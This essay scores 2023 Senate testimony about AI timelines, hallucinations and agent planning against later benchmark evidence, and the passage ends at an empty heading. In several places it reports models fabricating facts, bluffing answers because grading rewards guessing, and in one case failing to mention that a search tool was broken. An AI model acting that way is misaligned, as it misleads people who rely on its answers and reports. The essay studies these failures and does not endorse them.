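Marcus's remark about AGI gives a number of years but no probability. One way to get a probability from it is to treat fifty years as the median, so that AGI is as likely to arrive before then as after. If the chance is also the same in every year, the probability that AGI arrives within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/50)

At t = 50 the formula gives one half, as it should. The yearly chance is about 1.4 percent. The cumulative chance is about 3.6 percent over the 2.63 years from May 16, 2023, to the end of 2025, and about 6 percent by the end of 2027.

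The median alone does not settle these numbers. Other curves with the same median give quite different results for the first few years.

| Assumption | Formula | By the end of 2025 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly chance stays the same | 1 − 2^(−t/50) | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Every date in the next hundred years is equally likely | t/100 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| The yearly chance starts near zero and rises | 1 − 2^(−(t/50)²) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
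| The yearly chance starts high and falls | 1 − 2^(−√(t/50)) | 15% | 19% |

The rising curve probably fits Marcus's view best, because he told Blumenthal that some basic paradigms had not been invented yet. The falling curve would suit someone who, unlike Marcus, thought that existing methods might be nearly enough and that the wait would be long if they were not.

If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the constant curve would have a Brier score of 0.001 and the falling curve 0.022. Both are excellent, but against a baseline that gives AGI a 10 percent chance, their skill scores would be 0.87 and −1.2, because the baseline's error is so small that tiny differences change the ratio greatly. It is better to report the Brier score for a single claim and calculate skill only for a set of claims.

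Such a short wait also does little to distinguish long forecasts from each other. If LeCun's decade or two means a median of fifteen years, the same formula gives a 10 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2025. The absence of AGI by then would be 96 percent likely on Marcus's figure and 90 percent on LeCun's, which favors Marcus by a ratio of only 1.07 to 1. Changes in AGI estimates since 2023 may well be more informative than the absence of AGI.

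### When one failure is enough

Marcus wrote of harmful chatbot advice to teenagers, "I don't see how current technology can fully avoid such things." The natural reading is that the technology of 2023 would sometimes give teenagers harmful advice. Taken literally, the sentence describes only what Marcus could see, so no later event could make it false.

The scorer can keep his claim even though it makes an exception for restricting access by age, because no such restriction was working when he wrote. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman had told Ossoff a month earlier that ChatGPT's users had to be at least 18, or 13 with a parent's permission, and that people got around such safeguards all the time.

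One bad answer anywhere is enough to make the claim true. If the chance of failure in each conversation is f, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a system fails on average once per million conversations, the chance of at least one failure in ten million conversations is 99.995 percent. The claim that a system will fail at least once would be true of a reckless system and also of one that gave better advice than most adults.

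It is also almost impossible to refute by testing. Even if testers held 3,000 conversations without a failure, they could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about one in a thousand.

This is why the claim earns little credit. The usual 90 percent baseline would give Marcus too much credit here, because anyone who knew how many people used chatbots could have put the chance at 99 percent or more. A 99 percent baseline has a Brier score of 0.0001, so even a perfect forecast could improve on it by only that amount.

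The remark was still reasonable advice to Congress, because a senator writing rules to protect children may need to know that nobody can guarantee their safety. But to make a checkable forecast of how good the models would be, Marcus would have needed to name a rate, such as one harmful answer in every hundred test conversations. He did not, so he should get neither credit nor blame for the result.

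### Putting numbers in a witness's mouth

Marcus never said 3.6 percent, and he told Blumenthal that it was hard to put timelines on AI. He could fairly object that the scorer invented a forecast and then graded him on it.

Professional forecasters make similar complaints. Some told Lehner and colleagues that a phrase like "backing down" expressed something that a yes-or-no event would lose, and many think that numbers suggest too much precision. Stastny and Lehner (2018) note in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* that making experts produce numbers may also put them at a disadvantage, because they don't normally communicate that way. They therefore took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports in the experts' own words and had experienced analysts estimate the probabilities that the wording implied.

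Leaving a vague forecast unconverted also has a drawback, because the witness can later reinterpret it to fit the outcome, and critics can reinterpret it to contradict the outcome. Lehner and colleagues expected that a forecaster who had written "fair chance" would later remember meaning a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it did not.

A scorer can best answer the objection by publishing a range of readings next to the witness's exact words and labeling the numbers as readings. Marcus's fifty years, for example, can be read as a probability of anywhere from 0.2 to 15 percent that AGI arrives by the end of 2025. Every figure in that range makes AGI by then unlikely, so the verdict does not depend on which probability curve the scorer assumes. If plausible readings of a statement lead to opposite verdicts, the scorer should leave it unscored.

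## Checking the claim that models would keep making things up

Marcus told Blumenthal that chatbots were "going to hallucinate medical advice," and LeCun told Warner that language models were "not very good for producing things that are factually correct." LeCun was describing the models of 2023, while Marcus was making a forecast. Marcus gave no error rate, so a scorer could take him to mean that errors would still occur, that they would still be common in ordinary use, or that the rate would not fall much.

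Whether the claim held up depends on this choice. At the end of 2025, models still made things up often enough to matter to an ordinary user, but the rate had probably fallen by about half in a year and a half.

It is reasonable to call errors "common" if at least one answer in a hundred contains a significant factual error, and to say the error rate has fallen "not much" if it has dropped by less than half since GPT-4, the leading model when Marcus testified. Both thresholds are round numbers, and someone who chose stricter or looser ones would sometimes reach a different verdict.

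### What an error rate measures

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. One person wrote each question, another answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. That left 4,326 questions. A third person then answered 1,000 of them and matched the expected answer 94.4 percent of the time. After looking into the mismatches, OpenAI estimated that about 3 percent of the test was faulty.

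The questions in SimpleQA are hard on purpose. The question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to drop the question unless at least one answer was wrong. A model that gets 60 percent of SimpleQA wrong is therefore not wrong 60 percent of the time in ordinary use.

A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, while a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the tested model hedges. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly ever declined to answer, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third of the time. The first three rows below come from Wei and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those by division.

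| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Wrong | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Not attempted | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 61% | 56% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right | 98% | 51% |

For every hundred questions, GPT-4o attempted 34 more than Claude. It got about 9 more right and about 25 more wrong.

Whether that makes it the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p points, GPT-4o scores 38.2 − 60.8p per 100 questions and Claude scores 28.9 − 36.1p. The two are level when p is about 0.38. Above that, Claude was the better model to ask, even though it answered fewer questions correctly. For a question about drug interactions, p is surely far higher. Wei and colleagues also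 considered a penalty of 9, at which no model they tested would have scored above zero.

Leaving aside refusals, the last three ways of counting in the table give 61, 61 and 98 percent for GPT-4o, and 36, 56 and 51 percent for Claude. People call all of them error rates or hallucination rates, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a headline figure.

Web search also changes the result. Each SimpleQA answer had to have a link to a page that supported it, so a model with a search tool should be able to look up most of them. Without search, the same questions test which answers the model learned in training and whether it declines to guess at the rest.

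### Did errors still occur?

They did, at the end of 2025 and in December 2026.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, counts court filings with invented citations. In each one, a person who should have checked a machine's false statement failed to catch it. Altman had told Blumenthal that users were "pretty sophisticated" and understood that they had to verify the models' output, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He also worried that people would think less critically as the models improved.

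Charlotin's count can show whether hallucinations still happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and then checked properly. The count will also rise if more lawyers use AI or more judges look for invented cases, even while the models get better.

Marcus's forecast was specifically about medical advice, which is harder to check. HealthBench, a widely used test, scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3 out of 100 on the main version and 64.7 on a version for clinicians, up from 57.0 and 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an answer can lose points for leaving out useful information, so the missing points can't be counted as hallucinations. OpenAI also thinks noise in the main version now limits how high the best models can score.

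The weakest reading of the forecast needs no such test, since a single piece of invented advice makes it true. Marcus was right on that reading, but he gets little credit for it, because even Altman had conceded that the models made mistakes.

### Were errors still common in ordinary use?

The most relevant developer figures for the end of 2025 are OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2, which it released that December. OpenAI used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access check the answers. According to a summary by the news site Aigazine, 0.8 percent of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error.

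Those figures are consistent because a response usually contains several claims. If each claim independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims has about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one error. A company can accurately advertise the 0.8 percent rate even though its users get errors in closer to 6 percent of responses.

Journalists found many more problems in answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

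The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers, but that is not a hallucination rate. In their full report, they identify sourcing as the biggest cause, affecting 31 percent of answers, and an answer can have its facts right while crediting the wrong broadcaster. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other assistants.

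The closest figure to a hallucination rate is the 20 percent of answers that had major accuracy issues. That category includes outdated information as well as invented details, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*.

Several things could explain why the journalists' 20 percent is so much higher than OpenAI's 5.8 percent. News is hard for a model because the facts may have changed that morning. The assistants in the study also predated GPT-5, and a journalist may notice errors that an automatic grader misses. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Marcus complained in his opening statement about search engines that "routinely make things up," and that was still a fair description for news in mid-2025.

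Other tests found that models still make things up when given the right material. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested responses to questions about supplied documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 percent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. Because the sample is tiny, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 45 percent.

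*Mind2Web 2* (2025) tested web-searching agents on longer research tasks and counted a hallucination when an answer had no support or cited a page that did not support it. The best system, OpenAI's Deep Research, hallucinated at least once in 23 percent of tasks, and every other system did so in at least half.

Averages can also hide groups of users who get worse answers. GPT-5 did best of the models tested on the Arabic questions in *HalluScore* (2026), but 25 percent of its answers still contained factual errors. The questions were of a kind that tends to cause hallucinations, and false premises led every model into errors, so GPT-5 would probably make errors less often on an Arabic speaker's ordinary questions.

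If the threshold for "common" is one answer in a hundred, errors were still common at the end of 2025 by both OpenAI's results and the broadcasters'. If it is one in ten, the claim would be true by the broadcasters' results and false by OpenAI's. The broadcasters' results take priority under the rule of preferring a test from outside the company, but their study covers only news, a small part of what people ask chatbots about.

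The claim is less certain to hold in December 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and warned that error rates would be much higher than in normal use. The results are therefore useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often an ordinary answer is wrong. If GPT-5.2's rate had halved twice since December 2025, about 1.5 percent of responses would contain a major error. The claim is probably still true at the one-in-a-hundred threshold, though perhaps not for much longer.

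### Had the rate fallen?

OpenAI had already reported progress when Marcus testified. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements in open-ended answers, and 29 points higher on tasks where it had to stick to a given text, such as writing a summary.

Two years later, a newer model did worse on some tests. In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's safety and abilities, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The card compared them with o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people.

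| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |

The last row assumes that the other two are shares of all the questions, as their totals suggest. OpenAI expected a small model like o4-mini to do badly because it has less knowledge of the world. The result for the larger o3 was more surprising. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

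Answering more questions is only part of the explanation, because o3's answers were also wrong more often, about 36 percent of the time compared with 25 percent for o1. The additional questions it answered may have been harder, or o3 may have been worse at detecting when its answers were likely to be wrong. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

SimpleQA shows a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4o got 61 percent of the questions wrong in 2024, o1 got 44 percent wrong and o3 got 51 percent wrong. Someone looking only at hard questions in spring 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the error rate had not fallen much.

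Error rates fell more clearly on ordinary prompts with web search. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* stated that GPT-5's responses were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. On the test that Aigazine summarized, the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3 percent for GPT-5 to 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8 percent for GPT-5.2, all for the versions that reason before answering.

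GPT-5.2 had about 44 percent of GPT-4o's error rate, if the two comparisons can fairly be combined, but they used different tests and OpenAI ran both. GPT-4o came out a year after GPT-4, so the error rate has probably fallen a little further than that since Marcus's testimony.

Outside evidence suggests a smaller improvement over a shorter period. ASIS, an association for security professionals, compared the broadcasters' study with one the BBC published in February 2025 and reported that the share of answers with significant issues had dropped from 51 to 37 percent. The 37 percent figure is presumably for the comparable part of the later study, since that study's overall figure was 45 percent.

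The claim that the rate would not fall much was therefore probably false by the end of 2025, at least for the way most people used chatbots. It was closer to true for difficult questions answered without search.

By December 2026 the evidence against this claim was much stronger. In May OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, had made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, according to Signal and Syntax (2026). In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested both models on tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was not working. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

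The best independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced its test of factual knowledge, which penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly, as in the last row of the SimpleQA table. In April 2026 the lowest rate was 17 percent, for a version of Grok 4.20, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience Index*. By the start of November it was 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Between those dates, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

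Memorized test questions, which Marcus warned about, do not seem to explain these results. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions and on the secret ones differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Argon had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, but it can have answered no more than about 48 percent of the questions correctly. This rough estimate relies on the net score that Artificial Analysis also publishes, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong. That makes its hallucination rate about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 percent and a net score of 54, which works out to about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. The limit of 48 percent for Argon follows from its net score not being among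 the top three. Argon was wrong about 2 percent of the time and left about half the questions without a full answer.

In late 2026, the most accurate model on this test still usually guessed when it did not have the answer. Developers had shown that they could make a model much more careful, but the most careful model answered far fewer of the test's questions correctly.

### Why models guess

Marcus called the unreliability of 2023 systems "inherent." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to think he was partly right. They argue that the first stage of training produces errors, and that the way developers grade models afterwards encourages guessing.

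In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. Some facts don't follow a pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from grammar or from other people's birthdays. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

To show that this would happen even with flawless training text, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognizing one. Imagine a collection of statements, half of them valid and half false. The model can serve as a judge of them: a statement passes if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers prove that

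error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ possible wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. They argue that pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know," and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is only about half a percent. If the model misjudges 10 percent of the statements and δ is zero, it will make errors at least 19 percent of the time when it writes its own.

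For facts without a pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further, and could in principle teach it to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Under that rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A company that wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses.

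Their remedy is to put a penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is c can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t at 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points, and bluffing no longer pays.

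This remedy can work only if models' confidence tracks their accuracy to some degree. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that it does. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. When the researchers asked o1-preview each question 100 times, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was right.

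Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is unavoidable only in base models, which have been through pretraining alone. To show that it can be avoided, they describe a program that answers questions from a stored list, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but few people would want to use it. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

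Other papers put more weight on the limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading makes hallucination worse, but treats some baseline rate of it as guaranteed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. A model that failed on only one question in a billion would be consistent with that proof. The proof also counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes "I don't know."

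The paper therefore supports Marcus if "inherent" means that pretraining creates a strong tendency to make things up, but not if it means that developers can't do much about it. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which would like the problem to be fixable, but that doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid. The proposed fix is less certain than the explanation of the problem. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new grading to see whether it worked, and they cautioned that search is not a complete solution, because a model can still score higher by guessing when the search finds nothing.

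### The forecasts that the problem would be solved

In 2023, outside Congress, two heads of AI companies forecast the opposite of what Marcus did. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, and Altman each expected the hallucination problem to be largely solved within about two years. This paraphrase is enough for a rough verdict, but a strict score would need their exact words, because a forecast that errors will be nearly gone has to be checked against how many remain, and a forecast that the problem will be much smaller against how far the rate has fallen.

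Either way, they took a bigger risk than Marcus, because they gave a date and predicted a change that many researchers doubted would come so soon.

Two years after 2023, in the summer of 2025, the broadcasters' journalists found major accuracy issues in one answer out of five. By December, OpenAI's own figures implied an error rate a little under half of GPT-4o's. That is a large improvement in about a year and a half, but few people would call a problem largely solved when nearly half the errors remain. If the forecast was unhedged, the usual range of 85 to 99 percent gives it a very poor Brier score, between 0.72 and 0.98. Marcus's claim about medical advice scores 0.02 or better, but on a much easier question.

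The forecast looks better a year after its deadline. Gemini 4 Argon gives about two wrong answers per hundred hard questions, so one could call the problem largely solved for that model if a chatbot only has to be right or admit that it does not know, but not if it has to answer every time. Altman's more cautious statement to the Senate, that the models were getting more accurate, held up better than the forecast he made elsewhere.

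## Checking the claim that models would stay unreliable and poor at planning

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Marcus told the subcommittee about the "inherent unreliability of current systems" and imagined people in twenty years recalling that the AI of 2023 "couldn't really do planning." LeCun told Warner that current language models were not capable of planning. Unreliability can cause more trouble in an agent than in a chatbot, because a user can ignore one false answer, while an agent that goes wrong on the fifth of fifty steps may base the other forty-five on the mistake.

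The claim about reliability held up better than the claim about planning. By the end of 2025, the best agents could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer five hours, which is hard to do without some planning. But they failed too often to do such work unsupervised. As of December 2026, the planning claim looks even weaker, while the reliability claim holds for ordinary work and is borderline for well-defined programming tasks.

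Neither witness set a threshold for planning or reliability. A reasonable standard is that the planning claim is false once a language model agent finishes at least half of a varied set of many-step tasks that each take a skilled person an hour. A model is unreliable if it fails at least 10 percent of tasks of that length. By these standards, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time can plan but is unreliable.

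### The compounding-error argument

In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect long outputs to go wrong. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere wrong, with no way back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is

(1 − e)^n

The same formula applies to an agent that takes n steps.

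| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At a 1 percent error rate, the chance of success halves every 69 steps. At 0.1 percent it halves every 693.

LeCun concluded that language models needed a major redesign. But the formula is also a reason for optimism, because cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step scores only slightly higher on a test of single steps, but it can now finish most hundred-step tasks.

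He did not make this argument to the senators, so it doesn't affect his score, but it is still the clearest reason anyone gave for expecting the problem to last. It assumes that any error ruins the result, and that the chance of an error at each step is the same regardless of what happened in earlier steps.

### Errors that an agent can repair

Suppose that the agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors. Its chance of finishing becomes

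(1 − e(1 − r))^n

A model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps completes a hundred-step task 37 percent of the time. If it repairs nine in ten of those errors, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the same as if it had made only a tenth as many errors.

Agents got better at not repeating failed actions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined failed attempts at its own tasks by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by the reasoning model o1 (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 attempts, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Poor planning or a poor choice of tools accounted for 6 of o1's failures and 4 of GPT-4's, but o1 was failing at harder tasks, so this difference does not show that it planned worse.

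Results from reasoning models also count against the version of the argument about tokens. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Gemini 4 Neon produced an average of about 9,850 tokens of reasoning per question and got 96.8 percent right on a single try. If one wrong token ruined an answer, the model could have made only about one such error in 300,000 tokens. Much more likely, it makes many errors and corrects them. More reasoning also tended to help, whereas the formula predicts that longer outputs fail more often. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from low effort to its highest setting, the share of question groups it got right every time rose from 35 to 68 percent.

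Self-correction has limits, though. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the later error rate of models that did not reason before acting. Qwen3, a Chinese model, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first. Asking a model to reconsider can also lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Whether self-correction works depends largely on where the feedback comes from, because a failed software test gives an agent new information, while a request to think again may not.

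### How long a task can agents finish?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour one it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Skilled people spent 2,529 hours attempting the tasks so that METR could estimate how long each one takes. The researchers then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve:

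chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so one with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

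In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks. The last row below comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
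| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the last row may not be strictly comparable with the others.

The time horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's newer estimate for models released since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

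By then the test was running out of hard tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its newest results, from November 2026, use longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are also getting harder to measure.

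The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so some of the early growth from GPT-4's few minutes was easier than the growth from half an hour to five hours.

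### Half the time and four times in five

A 50 percent horizon is a generous measure of how much work someone could hand over to a model. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success by METR's original method, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, though both had doubled at about the same rate.

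These figures can be used to test the compounding-error formula. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of success decays like a radioactive element, with a constant risk of failure for each minute of the task. If so, the 80 percent horizon should be log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or about a third, of the 50 percent horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, well above the 25 minutes METR measured.

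GPT-5 did worse than a constant risk of failure would predict on fairly short tasks, and apparently better on long ones. At four times its horizon, a constant risk would give it a 6 percent chance of success, while METR's curve gives about 24 percent. The 24 percent figure partly reflects METR's choice of curve.

Results on individual tasks suggest why the formula fits badly. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest were mixed. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, tasks of similar length would all have similar odds of success. Much of GPT-5's failure instead came from particular tasks that it could not do, however many times it tried.

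### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Altman told Blumenthal in 2023 that systems like GPT-4 were "good at doing tasks, not jobs." METR gives a similar warning about its own measurements. A computer can score every task in the original set, and developers can most easily train a model by trial and error on that kind of work. The human times also reflect how long the tasks take somebody new to a project. On some of METR's own programming work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

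Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messy tasks but were improving at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the results on the messy half should have been the headline, because no model had a success rate above 30 percent on it. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, accepted that some of METR's work made sense but denied that the graph meant much.

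Two other results from 2025 support the critics. METR ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers and found that AI tools from early 2025 made them 19 percent slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. A tool that finishes half of a set of tasks can easily slow down an expert who has to work out which half. But the trial measured people and tools together, so it can't show how well the models planned. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. An agent can fail such a project because it plans badly or because it can't detect errors in a drawing.

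The models of 2026 are much better, but the gap between tidy tasks and ordinary work remains. In a small METR experiment from November 2026, people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. Everybody in the experiment used AI, so it did not retest whether using AI is better than working without it.

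METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Tasks that require judgment seem to be harder for models. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

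The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' general benchmark scores to estimate their METR-style horizons, meaning the length of task they could complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison is evidence against treating a horizon on METR's tasks as a horizon for office work.

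### Could they plan?

By the threshold set above, the claim that language models would stay poor at planning was false by the end of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February of that year, had a horizon of almost exactly an hour, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly past the threshold by November. METR's typical multi-hour task involves debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so an agent has to keep track of what it has tried and change its approach.

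The verdict applies to software and similar work on a computer. It also concerns what the models can do, while LeCun objected partly to how they do it. He did not count adapting plans from training as planning, and task scores can't show whether an agent that debugs a program for five hours is doing more than that.

LeCun's own statement holds up better than the general claim. In September 2023, when the best models had a horizon of a few minutes, he said that *current* models could not plan. The rule for ambiguous statements is to read them as descriptions, and as a description this one is blunt but fair. If it were read as an unhedged forecast about language models, its Brier score would be between 0.72 and 0.98. Marcus's remark about planning was also about the AI of 2023, so later progress doesn't contradict it either.

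LeCun also forecast that AI able to plan in the real world would "probably" arrive over the next decade. If the real world includes physical settings such as kitchens and roads, that forecast remains open until 2033. In software, language models with extra training could plan within about two years, though LeCun had expected this ability to come from a different kind of system.

By December 2026, the general claim that models would stay unreliable and poor at planning is less accurate. An agent that can finish half of a set of twelve-hour programming tasks plans better than some people, though it may still make bad choices when nobody has told it what a good result looks like.

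### Getting it right every time

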